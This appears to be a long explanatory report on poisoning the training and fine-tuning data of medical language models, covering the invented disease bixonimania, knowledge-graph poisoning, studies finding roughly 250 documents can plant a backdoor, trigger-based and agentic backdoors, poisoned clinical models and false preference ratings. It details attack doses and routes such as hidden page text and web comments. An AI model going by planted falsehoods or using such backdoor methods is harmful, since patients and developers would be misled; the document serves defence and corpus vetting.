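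Some maintainers have acted on these findings. Six image collections now publish a hash for each image, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Carlini and colleagues also gave the most popular download tool an option to check these hashes. But three large collections released after the first version of their paper came without hashes. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the snapshot weakness, but a corpus builder can't safely assume that anyone has fixed it.

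### Preprints and weak journals

Fabricated papers also get into the scientific literature, which a builder who distrusts the open web may use instead. Preprint servers post papers after a light check, before peer review. Peer-reviewed journals check more thoroughly but still miss some fabrications. In August 2025 the journal Medicine retracted a case report about a healthy man with his heart in his abdomen. According to The Scientist's *Tin Man Syndrome Paper Retracted, Author Admits to Fake Report*, the paper plagiarised a ten-year-old April Fools' joke. The retraction came a week after the magazine first wrote about the case.

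The journal Medicine retracted five other papers with shared authors at the same time. Retraction Watch (2025) lists their titles, which cover topics such as a drug reaction in a 16-year-old and an unusual course of lung cancer. Nothing in those titles would make a reader suspicious, and the heart paper might not have been retracted if the joke had been less famous.

Yang, Xu and colleagues, in *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models* (2024), measured how much damage one fake abstract can do. Their target was a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of medical facts stored as linked triples, such as a drug, the relation "may treat", and a disease. Software extracts the triples from published papers, and researchers use the graph to look for drugs worth testing against a disease. (Developers can also screen a model's answers against such a graph.)

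The researchers built their graph from 3,818,528 real abstracts. It covered 16,468 drugs, 5,379 diseases and 38,080 genes. They then took 400 drug-disease pairs and tried to make each drug look like a good treatment for its paired disease. For each pair, their system chose a false link that would raise the drug's ranking without looking out of place. The link could be indirect, such as one between the drug and a gene connected with the disease. ChatGPT wrote an abstract containing the false link, and a smaller biomedical model reworded it. The researchers added this single abstract to the real ones, reran the software and ranked the drugs again.

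Adding one fake abstract to 3.8 million real ones moved a drug–disease pair from the top 1,000 into the top ten in 71.3% of cases. Rare and new drugs were easier to promote than well-studied ones.

Yang and colleagues tried two detectors. The first discarded links that looked implausible given the rest of the graph. Its strictest setting weakened the attack but also removed many real links, which made the graph less useful. The second asked GPT-4 to judge the text of each abstract, and 78.2% of the fakes passed even a strict version of this test. Human readers couldn't easily tell the fakes from real abstracts either. Today's models may be better than GPT-4 at detecting fakes, but they can also write more convincing ones.

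The 71.3% figure doesn't apply to pretraining. The graph software can add a link between a drug and a disease from a single abstract, whereas language models seem to need repeated exposure to learn a fact, as Chang and colleagues found. A graph is also easier to protect, because its builder could require two independent papers for every link. That would block a single fake paper but also exclude genuine findings that only one team has reported.

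The study also found that a graph built from preprints was easier to poison than one built from Medline, a database of mostly peer-reviewed articles. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the higher quality of reviewed papers. Another possible explanation is that the Medline graph had more true links to outweigh a false one. Both graphs had the same number of drugs, genes and diseases, but the preprint graph drew on a single year of preprints, while the Medline graph drew on millions of abstracts.

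### The invented eye disease

In 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, planted a medical falsehood in the literature as an experiment. She invented "bixonimania", a discolouration of the eyelids supposedly caused by blue light from screens, and her team described it in two blog posts and two preprints.

She meant any attentive reader to recognize it as fake. "Mania" is a psychiatric term that no eye specialist would use, and the lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "lying loser". His university doesn't exist. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, the acknowledgements thank colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and at least one of the papers states that it is made up.

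Published accounts disagree about when all this happened. The preprint server and the journal involved give exact dates for most of it:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | A blog post introduces bixonimania |
| 26 April 2024 | The first preprint goes online, 11 days after submission |
| April 2024 | Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT treat the disease as real |
| 6 May 2024 | The second preprint goes online |
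| 27 November 2024 | A paper in the journal Cureus cites the disease as real |
| 30 March 2026 | Cureus retracts that paper |
| 7 April 2026 | Nature reports the experiment |
| 10 April 2026 | The server withdraws the second preprint |

La Nación's *Inventaron una enfermedad y lograron engañar a la IA* (2026) dates the start of the story to March 2024 and traces it to the two preprints, but the blog post appeared that month and the preprints came later. Straight Arrow News' *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed* starts on 26 April, when the server posted *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), and says the second preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), followed "several weeks later". The server's dates show a gap of ten days.

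The chatbots answered confidently. Copilot described the disease as "intriguing and relatively rare", and Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, gave its prevalence as one person in 90,000, a number that appears in the abstract of the first preprint. Osmanovic Thunström said in an interview for Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that chatbots also suggested bixonimania when given only symptoms, though only after they had ruled out conjunctivitis, allergies and other more likely causes.

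Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) studied 250 patients with dark circles under their eyes. In their Cureus paper, they called bixonimania "an emerging form" of that condition and said that research on its mechanism was under way. The journal retracted the paper after 16 months because of three irrelevant references, one of them to a fictitious disease, and the authors disagree with the decision (retraction notice, 2026).

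### Training or live search?

The first chatbot answers about bixonimania, in April 2024, are very unlikely to have come from training data. The blog post was then at most about six weeks old, and the first preprint was online for only the last five days of the month. It takes months to collect and filter text, pretrain a model on it, and then fine-tune and test the result. The developers of these chatbots had almost certainly finished collecting pretraining text before anyone had written the word "bixonimania". The episode is still often explained by training data. Dagens, a news site, reports that AI datasets absorbed the fake papers, and Osmanovic Thunström herself explains the result mainly through Common Crawl.

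The small number of documents also makes training a less likely explanation. Two blog posts and a preprint or two give a model very little to learn from, while live retrieval needs only one page and works as soon as a search engine has indexed it. Osmanovic Thunström also mentions chatbots' access to real-time information, so her account is consistent with retrieval.

Alternatively, a model asked about "bixonimania" may treat the disease as real and infer the rest from its name. That could explain a vague answer such as Copilot's, but it is unlikely to explain the figure of one in 90,000, or why a chatbot would name the disease when the user has mentioned only symptoms.

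Switching off search would distinguish these explanations. A tester would put the same questions to the same model many times, each in a new chat, and count the answers that contain planted details. The tester would also ask about a second invented disease that nobody has published anything about, to see how readily the model makes things up.

| Explanation | Search on | Search off | Unpublished disease, search off |
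|---|---|---|---|
| Live retrieval | Planted details | No planted details | Model doesn't recognise it |
| Training | Planted details | Planted details | Model doesn't recognise it |
| Guessing from the name | Plausible details that vary | Plausible details that vary | Plausible details that vary |

None of these accounts mentions such a test. A tester could still run one with an open-weight model on a computer with no internet connection. The model's training text would have to end between mid-2024 and March 2026, because the disease doesn't appear in earlier text and many later articles explain the hoax.

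Straight Arrow News asked Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT about bixonimania in the spring of 2026, and all three said it wasn't a real disease. This doesn't settle the matter either, since a web search would by then have turned up Nature's article.

The case is useful to a corpus builder even if all the chatbots' answers came from search. For 16 months, a peer-reviewed journal presented an invented disease as real, and anyone collecting medical text in that time could have included the false claim.

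### What the usual filters would have caught

A builder assembling a corpus on 1 January 2025 would have found the blog posts, both preprints and the Cureus paper online, none of them withdrawn or retracted.

A rule that admits only trusted sources would have removed the blogs and, if strict enough, the preprints. The Cureus paper would probably have stayed, because it was peer-reviewed and in PubMed Central, the main public archive of biomedical papers. A shorter list of journals would have excluded it, but every exclusion reduces coverage. Removing forums leaves less of the language that patients use for their symptoms, removing preprints delays information about new epidemics, and removing Wikipedia takes out much of the text in smaller languages, since Carlini and colleagues note that multilingual datasets rely on Wikipedia more heavily than English ones do.

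Source weighting is a milder option. The builder keeps the web but shows the model trusted text more often. The earlier example had 40 accurate pages and 40 false ones about a rare disorder. If 20 of the accurate pages come from trusted sources, and the model sees those four times and everything else once, it gets 100 accurate exposures (20 × 4 + 20) to 40 false ones, and the false share falls from 50% to 29%. But the model still sees 40 false pages, so weighting helps less if the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share. Weighting also backfires when the falsehood is in a trusted source, because the model would have seen the sentence in Cureus, for example, four times instead of once.

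Freezing the corpus and hashing every file protects it against later changes, such as a new picture at an expired domain. It doesn't catch files that were false to begin with, so all five bixonimania documents would have passed. Hash checks can also discard many harmless images when the builder has to download the files again from a public list. When Carlini and colleagues checked a 2018 image collection in 2023, only 1.1 million of the 2.9 million images still available matched their original hashes. Most of the others had presumably been resized or saved in a new format, but a strict check would discard them all. Looser fingerprints that tolerate small changes would keep more images, but an adversary can craft a different picture that still matches. A builder who can legally store the files should therefore download them once and keep that copy.

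Waiting before using a Wikipedia snapshot gives editors time to undo bad edits. Carlini and colleagues calculate that holding a snapshot for a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%, counting only edits that somebody eventually undoes. Wikipedia's edit history is public, so model builders can do this themselves. They can take an older snapshot and drop whatever experienced editors removed over the following week, though the text will then be a week out of date. If anyone's removals counted, an adversary could delete true statements to keep them out of the corpus.

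Deduplication removes repeated text, which limits an adversary who posts the same page on 100 sites. It does much less against paraphrases, and a language model can now produce 100 of those in minutes. The bixonimania documents were all different, so deduplication would have kept them. Deduplication can also make matters worse. If 30 health sites reprint an official drug warning word for word, and an adversary publishes 30 differently worded pages saying that the drug is safe, the deduplicated corpus contains one warning and 30 false reassurances. A builder can reduce this problem by recording how many sites carried a passage before deleting the copies, and by exempting official safety text from deduplication.

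A retraction check compares the papers in the corpus with published retraction notices. It barely reduces coverage, but it can discard good data: Cureus retracted a paper with observations of 250 real patients because of three references. On 1 January 2025, the check would have found nothing. It can't cover blogs, because blog posts aren't retracted, and it may miss copies of a paper on other websites that lack the paper's identifying number.

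So none of these filters would have reliably kept bixonimania out, but a check that takes less work might have. The builder could list every disease name in the corpus that is missing from standard medical vocabularies and have a clinician read the documents that mention it. For bixonimania, the clinician would have found a handful of pages, one of which says that the disease is made up. The clinician has to see the full papers, because the abstracts of both preprints open like those of ordinary research. The list would also include real new diseases, so it should prompt a review rather than automatic deletion. The check would miss a false claim that a familiar drug is safe in pregnancy, because every term in that claim is already in the standard vocabularies.

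Because retractions come so late, the builder should repeat the check after training, at each release and every few months after that. This works only if the builder keeps an index of the documents each model was trained on. A hospital that buys its model can't run the check itself, but it can ask the vendor for the snapshot dates, the list of sources and the date of the last retraction check.

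## Estimating how much poison it takes

No filter catches every planted document, so anyone building a training corpus also needs to know how many can get through before the model changes. Most estimates are based on two experiments. One used medical falsehoods and reported the amount of poison as a share of the training text, while the other used a backdoor and counted documents. The two experiments measured different things, because a falsehood has to compete with accurate text on its subject, which a backdoor usually doesn't have to do.

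### One token in 100,000

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a large public collection of text for training language models. They replaced 0.001% of the training tokens, or one in every 100,000, with medical misinformation. The poisoned models were more likely to make medical errors than models trained on the original text, but scored just as well on the usual medical benchmarks.

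According to NYU Langone, where the team works, AI software wrote the misinformation, including a fabricated study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia. The team also showed that an attacker could hide such articles in a web page's code, where crawling software would collect them but visitors wouldn't see them. The paper's abstract describes an attack on The Pile, and outsiders can't rerun GPT-4's pretraining with different text, so NYU Langone's description of injecting misinformation into GPT-4 and LLaMA 2 is misleading.

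This experiment is more relevant to a medical developer than the other, because it concerns medical facts and the attack needs no trigger. But it measured misinformation as a share of a single corpus, so a developer can't infer from it whether poisoning a corpus ten times as large would take ten times as much misinformation.

### 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the effect of corpus size directly, though with a backdoor instead of a medical claim. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The standard training set had 20 tokens per parameter, or 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and twice the standard amount. Each training set contained 100,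 250 or 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random, and the researchers ran every combination three times.

Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish. A model that learned the pattern would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce nonsense. Few attackers would want a medical model to do this, but the researchers could measure the behavior during pretraining, before a model has learned to follow instructions.

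Their measure was perplexity, which comes from the loss described earlier:

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{\text{average loss per token}}$$

A text's perplexity is 2 if the model gives each token a probability of 0.5, and 100 if it gives each a probability of 0.01. Gibberish is hard to predict, so its perplexity is high. The researchers had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, and they counted the backdoor as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

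With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed. With 250 it worked at every model size, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so in the largest corpus

$$250 \times 1{,}680 = 420{,}000 \text{ tokens}, \qquad \frac{420{,}000}{260 \text{ billion}} \approx 0.00016\%$$

The same documents made up 0.0035% of the text in the smallest model's standard corpus, about 22 times their share in the largest model's corpus, but the backdoor was about equally strong in both models.

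Anyone comparing Alber and colleagues' dose of 0.001% with Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, or 420,000 tokens, has to say how large the corpus is. In the 12-billion-token corpus, 0.001% would be 120,000 tokens, less than a third as many as Souly and colleagues used. In the 260-billion-token corpus, it would be 2.6 million, about six times as many. The two doses are equal at 42 billion tokens. In Dolma, a public corpus of 2.3 trillion tokens, 0.001% would be 23 million tokens, while 250 documents would still be 420,000.

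An attacker would have to post many more than 250 documents to get 250 into a corpus. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the losses for one route, comments on other people's web pages. The researchers found comments on 3.4% of the pages in a recent crawl. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those then passed a typical set of filters. At these rates, about 0.13% of attempts on random pages would succeed, so an attacker would need about 190,000 attempts, or about 6,300 if they tried only pages with comments. The researchers posted nothing on live sites, where moderators and anti-spam software would presumably remove some comments, so both numbers are probably too low.

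### Does the number or the share matter?

Souly and colleagues ran a second set of experiments to test whether the number of poisoned samples mattered more than their share of the data. They took a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and trained it further with a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. After a given number of poisoned samples, the attack success rate was about the same regardless of the share.

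The attack took more poisoned samples in total when many of them fell into the same batch. The researchers suspect that success depends on the number of separate updates that contain poison, which would favour an attacker whose documents are scattered through the corpus.

They also poisoned copies of Pythia saved about a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway through and near the end. The amount of clean text the model had already trained on made no difference. This supports the claim that the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share of the training data, but it doesn't support the figure of 250, because the backdoor took about 4,000 samples, or four batches of pure poison, to become reliable.

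The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open chat model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when it saw a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the success of the attack. They also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to give GPT-3.5 Turbo the German backdoor. It took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to push the success rate above 80%, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Their fitted curve for these runs is

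$$\text{attack success rate} \approx \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}}$$

where *n* is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. On this curve, going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number needed for 80% success by only about 17%. This is why the paper's title says "near-constant" and not "constant". The researchers warn that other formulas would fit their data about as well.

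The developer's settings mattered more than the size of the dataset. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiments, the number of poisoned examples needed rose from 20 to 90 as the researchers reduced the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. A hospital therefore can't apply a safe number from someone else's experiment to its own fine-tuning.

The share does matter for poison that is meant to make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted larger fractions of the pretraining text of small models and measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, Δ. It roughly followed

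$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

where ε is the poisoned share, and *C* and *a* depend on the model and how long it has trained. Adding clean text lowers ε and so reduces the damage. An attacker who wanted to spoil a model in general would have to keep up with the growth of the corpus.

### Why a falsehood is harder to plant than a backdoor

A rough calculation shows why clean text can dilute a falsehood but not a backdoor. Suppose that a model's answers simply follow the proportions in its training text. If *F* documents give the false answer and *T* documents give the true one, then

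$$\text{probability of the false answer} \approx \frac{F}{F+T}$$

An invented trigger appears nowhere in the clean text, so *T* stays at zero however much clean text the developer adds. The model can learn what should follow the trigger only from the planted documents. For a claim about a real drug, *T* grows with the corpus. The document counts in this table are invented.

| Subject of 250 planted documents | Accurate documents | Planted share | Planted share if the corpus grows tenfold |
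|---|---|---|---|
| An invented trigger | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| A rare disorder | 40 | 86% | 38% |
| A new drug | 1,000 | 20% | 2.4% |
| A common drug | 50,000 | 0.5% | 0.05% |

Real models do more than copy proportions, since they also draw on related facts, but there is some evidence for this pattern in medical text. *Diagnosing our datasets* (Jia, Sontag and Agrawal, 2025) examined 12 disputed medical claims in public corpora and in the models trained on them. The models' errors followed the share of documents that supported a claim more closely than the number of those documents.

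Two of the claims make an unusually neat comparison. By the researchers' estimate, Dolma contains about 330 documents supporting magnet therapy for arthritis and another 330 supporting the idea that vaccines contain microchips. The magnet documents are 66% of those that take a side, and the microchip documents are 4%. OLMo, which trained on Dolma, denied the microchip claim when asked for evidence but did not deny the magnet claim. (The microchip claim is also less plausible, which may account for some of the difference, and the researchers based each estimate on at most 100 documents.)

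In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued the pretraining of models with up to 7 billion parameters on statements about 52 facts, and varied the share of statements that were false. When 10% were false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. At 50% they gave it 27–33% of the time, and at 90% or more, over 55%. The abstract reports the last result for the whole range from 50% to 100%, which overstates the effect of an even mixture. Because the total amount of text was fixed, the number of false statements rose with their share, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the number from the effect of the share.

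In their results, common facts shifted more than specialised ones, which seems to contradict the idea that well-known facts are safer. The likely reason is that the training text contained only statements about the 52 facts, without the web's many accurate pages to offset their effect. If so, accurate documents protect a fact mainly while they remain in the training mixture. A developer who updates a finished medical model on a small batch of recent text would lose much of that protection, even for common drugs.

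A planted falsehood may also have an advantage over ordinary errors, because ordinary mistakes about a drug tend to differ from one another, while an adversary can repeat the same one every time. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) tested models trained on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct answer and once with a wrong one. When the wrong answers followed a pattern that the model could learn, the correct answer's share of the probability fell from about 5 points above an even split to about 7 points below it.

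Some claims without a trigger also meet little opposition, and for these the number of poisoned tokens seems to matter again. Graf and colleagues pretrained small models on web text with traces of material that favoured one brand over a rival. One of their three pairs was Pfizer and Moderna, the makers of Covid vaccines. They then measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a sentence praising the favoured brand than to the same sentence with the names swapped. They gave their doses as shares, but multiplying by the size of each corpus gives the number of tokens:

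| Model size (parameters) | Poisoned share | Poisoned tokens (approximate) | Shift towards the favoured brand (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | 26,000 | 3.0 |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 |

Doses of about 270,000 and 2.7 million tokens each had a similar effect in both models, although each dose was a ten times smaller share of the larger model's corpus. The comparison isn't perfect, because the models also differ in size. But the result makes sense if ordinary web text rarely includes opinions on which of two brands is better, since a larger corpus would then add little to counter the planted opinion.

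### Rare diseases and new drugs

Chang and colleagues' experiments suggest that a falsehood must be repeated enough times for a model to retain it. It must also make up a large enough share of the training text on the subject. A few hundred pages about a rare disease could meet both conditions.

Even everyday clinical language can be rare in a training corpus. Jia and colleagues looked up AVSS, an abbreviation for "afebrile, vital signs stable". It appears 10,766 times in one collection of hospital discharge notes, but only about 12 documents in Dolma connect it with its meaning. Every model they tested except Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to explain it. An adversary who wanted to teach a model a different meaning would face very few documents that give the correct one.

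They also found that larger models coped better with rare terms. This is good for accuracy, but it suggests that larger models may also learn a planted falsehood from fewer documents. *Rewriting History* (2025) reports that adding documents about a fact consistently helped models learn it, but that some models still didn't.

Training data about a new drug is vulnerable because there is so little of it. If a developer collects a corpus a month after the drug's approval, it may contain little about the drug besides the official label, a few trial reports and press coverage. An adversary who publishes early could supply much of the text about the drug, and the developer might keep using that corpus long after accurate articles have appeared.

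Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, studied how hard it is to change what a large model has already learned. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion parameters, on AI-written documents that treated a false claim as true. The model typically adopted the claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. Claims that were more plausible given the model's earlier training were easier to plant, while claims that contradicted basic science needed more documents and held up less well when challenged. The earlier training data contained nothing to contradict false claims about later events, and the model often rated these claims as plausible from the start. A false but believable claim about a side effect of a drug approved last month would fall into this group.

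The same researchers rewrote their documents to cite well-known institutions, invented ones or none, and this made no difference to whether the model adopted the claim. Corpus builders therefore shouldn't assume that a model will give less weight to an unknown clinic's website. If some sources deserve less weight, builders have to reduce it when they assemble the corpus.

Developers can use the data map's record of how much material covers each important topic to set a target for accurate documents. To keep 250 planted documents to no more than 10% of the text on a topic, the corpus needs at least 2,250 accurate ones. Where a topic has only a few dozen documents, a clinician can read them all. For a drug too new to have much accurate text, it may be safer to have the model retrieve the official label when someone asks about the drug. None of this helps against a backdoor with an invented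 trigger, because no accurate document mentions the trigger.

### What survives further training

A model usually goes through a lot of clean training after being trained on poisoned data. Souly and colleagues found that this weakens a backdoor slowly. In one run, they poisoned Pythia near the end of pretraining, then continued with clean text. The attack success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the amount of training, so each further drop of the same size took several times as much clean text as the last. How long the backdoor lasted also depended on how the poison was mixed into the data, but the researchers tried only three mixtures and drew no general rule from them.

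Clean fine-tuning worked better. When the poison came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the success rate close to zero. Targeted correction took far fewer examples: 50 to 100 German questions with English answers greatly weakened the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and with at least 100 the success rate was below 30%. But those examples addressed the exact misbehaviour the researchers had planted, and a developer who doesn't know what a backdoor does can't write them.

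Souly and colleagues used 250 documents to make models produce gibberish, but they did not then give those models the fine-tuning and preference training that a commercial chatbot receives. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, included this later training when they tested a more harmful backdoor, which made an AI agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer. They pretrained models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then gave them clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its score. In the strongest version of the attack, the largest model (4 billion parameters) ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.0% of prompts after fine-tuning, and on 92.7% after all three stages. For the smallest model (600 million parameters), the final figure was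 13.1%.

The attack was much weaker at low doses. A different trigger produced the command on 20.0% of prompts at the full dose, but on only 1.4% in a comparable run with 2,500 poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues' successful attack used 250 documents and had a far larger effect. The low-dose result comes from a single training run, so the exact figure may be unreliable, but it suggests that 250 documents may be too few to plant a complicated behaviour that lasts through all of a model's later training.

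Planted opinions followed the opposite trend with model size. In Graf and colleagues' experiments, clean instruction tuning removed more of the effect from larger models. At a dose of 0.1%, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift towards the favoured brand, and the two largest kept less than 15%. This may be because instruction tuning changes how a model answers ordinary questions, including questions about brands, but never includes the trigger and so doesn't train the model out of a backdoor. All these models are tiny by commercial standards. Neither study pretrained a model with more than 4 billion parameters, and Souly and colleagues stopped at 13 billion, so it is unclear whether either trend continues in models many times larger.

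Correcting a falsehood may also leave some of its effects in place. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models, the largest with 48 billion parameters, on 1,000 false statements per fact, for example that Berlin is the capital of France. When tested directly, the models preferred the false capital at least 95.8% of the time. The researchers then used the models' yes-or-no answers in a guessing game, where a fixed rule picked the capital from eight cities. The rule picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after truthful training. Some models that still preferred the true capital when tested directly also made more wrong picks in the game.

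Further training on true statements corrected the model's direct answers but not all of the decisions that depended on them. After retraining, a medical model might similarly state the correct maximum dose of a drug but still exceed it in a treatment plan. A developer who has corrected a planted falsehood should therefore test the model on treatment plans as well as on the fact.

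## Vetting fine-tuning and feedback data

An attacker who wants to affect one hospital's model can poison its fine-tuning data more easily than its pretraining text. Graf and colleagues estimate that an outsider would have to post thousands of web comments to get 250 documents into a corpus. If a contractor writes 100 of the 5,000 examples for a hospital's fine-tuning set, all 100 go in unless somebody checks them.

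Each poisoned example has more influence in fine-tuning than in pretraining. A hundred examples make up 2% of a set of 5,000, but only 0.00001% of a corpus of a billion documents. The larger share helps an attacker most with planting falsehoods. A backdoor depends more on the number of examples, which can be small. Souly and colleagues needed 50 to 90 in their GPT-3.5 Turbo runs. Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, found a threshold of about 50 in open models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, whether the fine-tuning set held 1,000 examples or 10,000. One person could write that many in a day or two. Fine-tuning also comes late in training, so less clean data follows to weaken the poison.

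Attackers alter different things in different kinds of data. In instruction data, the attacker pairs a request with a bad answer. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that organisations often gather these pairs from crowdworkers or open-source communities and find them difficult to vet. Clinical notes may serve as text for the model to imitate or come with a label, such as whether the patient died, so the attacker can change either the text or the label. With preference ratings, the attacker only has to choose the worse of two answers.

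### Experiments with medical models

The earliest medical experiments, from 2024, used models far weaker than today's. In *BadCLM*, Lyu, Bi and colleagues (2024) planted a backdoor in software that reads notes from a patient's first 48 hours in intensive care and predicts whether the patient will die in hospital. They trained on 14,068 visits from MIMIC-III, a public collection of de-identified hospital records, after inserting a trigger into some of the notes and reversing their labels. When the trigger was present, the four models they tested gave the attacker's prediction 88% to 91% of the time.

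The backdoored models worked about as well on ordinary notes as models without the backdoor. Lyu and colleagues measured this by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. ClinicalBERT, a model pretrained on hospital notes, had an AUC of 0.79 with or without the backdoor.

The researchers tried the attack in both directions, and the second result is more convincing than the first. Making dying patients look safe worked 90% of the time, but 88% of the test patients survived, and a useless model that predicted survival for everyone would score 100% on this attack. The results don't include a clean model's score, so they don't show how much of the 90% came from the backdoor. Making survivors look as if they would die also worked 90% of the time, and a general tendency to predict survival can't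 explain that.

Lyu and colleagues also changed the training software, adding a loss term that made parts of the model concentrate on the trigger. Somebody who can only write notes can't do this, so the experiment is better evidence about downloaded models than about models that a hospital trains with its own software.

Das, Tariq and colleagues (2024) tested two attacks in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, one that changed only the data and one that edited the model's parameters directly. They fine-tuned BioGPT, a small biomedical language model, on 65,000 de-identified notes about breast cancer from the Mayo Clinic, then trained it on questions and answers with a wrong treatment in each answer. When asked what to prescribe for diarrhoea, a poisoned model recommended mesna, a drug that protects the bladder during chemotherapy, instead of the correct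 answer, loperamide. It also gave a fluent but false explanation of how mesna helps.

The test set's 1,936 question-answer pairs came from only 44 questions. Das and colleagues conclude that standard measures of text quality hardly distinguish the poisoned models from clean ones. Their fluency scores support this, as the poisoned model's text even had a lower perplexity than the clean model's, 22 against 39. But overlap with the correct answers fell from 1.00 to 0.73, so a hospital with a list of correct answers would have had some warning. The researchers call the attack clean-label because the poisoned answers are grammatical and make sense, but the answers were medically wrong, and an oncologist who read them could have caught the errors.

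Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) ran a larger study with newer models, *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, published in Nature Communications. They tested one task each from prevention, treatment and diagnosis: whether to recommend a Covid vaccine, which drugs to prescribe, and which tests to order. They took 1,200 discharge notes from MIMIC-III, had GPT-4 shorten them, and generated a normal and a harmful answer to each task for every note. They used 1,000 notes for fine-tuning and 200 for testing. The table shows how often each model made a recommendation after fine-tuning on normal answers and after fine-tuning on harmful ones.

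| Model | Covid vaccine | Dangerous drug combination | Ultrasound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.5% → 20.4% | 0.5% → 60.2% | 49.5% → 97.0% |
| GPT-4 | 99.5% → 2.5% | 1.0% → 77.1% | 19.9% → 77.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% → 12.9% | 5.5% → 94.5% | 36.3% → 100% |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B (a medical model) | 88.6% → 2.5% | 1.5% → 74.1% | 23.9% → 84.6% |

The poisoned models gave reasons for their advice, as unpoisoned models would, and some of the advice was dangerous. They recommended ibuprofen for patients with kidney disease and MRI scans for unconscious patients with pacemakers. Newer models were no safer, and Llama 3.3 was easier to corrupt than the Llama 2 models.

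These figures appear to come from models trained on harmful answers alone, so they don't show that a few bad notes can corrupt a medical model. When the researchers mixed harmful and normal answers, the effect grew with the harmful share, and for CT scans and X-rays it levelled off only at about 75%. The researchers say that the attack requires a substantial number of poisoned samples. It makes sense that it needed more than Tan and colleagues' 50 examples, because it had no trigger. The harmful answers had to compete with the normal ones to change the model's advice for every patient. The attack would also be easy to find, because a clinician who asked the poisoned GPT-4 about vaccination for ten patients would probably see it advise against the vaccine every time.

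General medical exams would not have revealed the problem so easily. On three standard question sets, the poisoned versions of GPT-4o mostly scored close to the clean ones. The largest gap was on PubMedQA, where the model poisoned on prescribing scored 61.2% and its clean counterpart 67.7%. That gap is larger than chance would explain, but the clean model for ordering tests scored only 61.6%, so a buyer would have no reason to find 61.2% suspicious.

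Yang, Jin and colleagues propose checking a model's parameters for signs of poisoning. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 with a common method called LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains small additional matrices. The largest values in these matrices tended to be bigger after training on poisoned data, and bigger with 100% poisoned data than with 50%. They suggest this is because pushing a model away from its intended behaviour takes larger changes.

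A hospital would struggle to use this sign. As the researchers acknowledge, judging whether a model's values are unusually large requires a clean model for comparison. Harmless data that greatly changed the model's behavior might also produce large values. The comparison also included no poisoned share below 50%. Shrinking the largest values in a poisoned model cut the attack's success rate on X-rays from 100% to 72% but had less effect on tasks that were easier to attack.

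### How a false rating changes the reward

A false rating reaches the language model only through the reward model's scores. Suppose raters compare a safe answer *A* with a dangerous answer *B* to questions about one drug, and a share *f* of them falsely choose *B*. Under the formula given earlier for preference ratings, the scores that fit these choices best satisfy

$$r(A) - r(B) = \log\frac{1-f}{f}$$

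When 10% of the choices are false, the safe answer scores 2.2 points higher than the dangerous one. At 50% the two answers score the same, and at 60% the dangerous answer scores 0.41 points higher.

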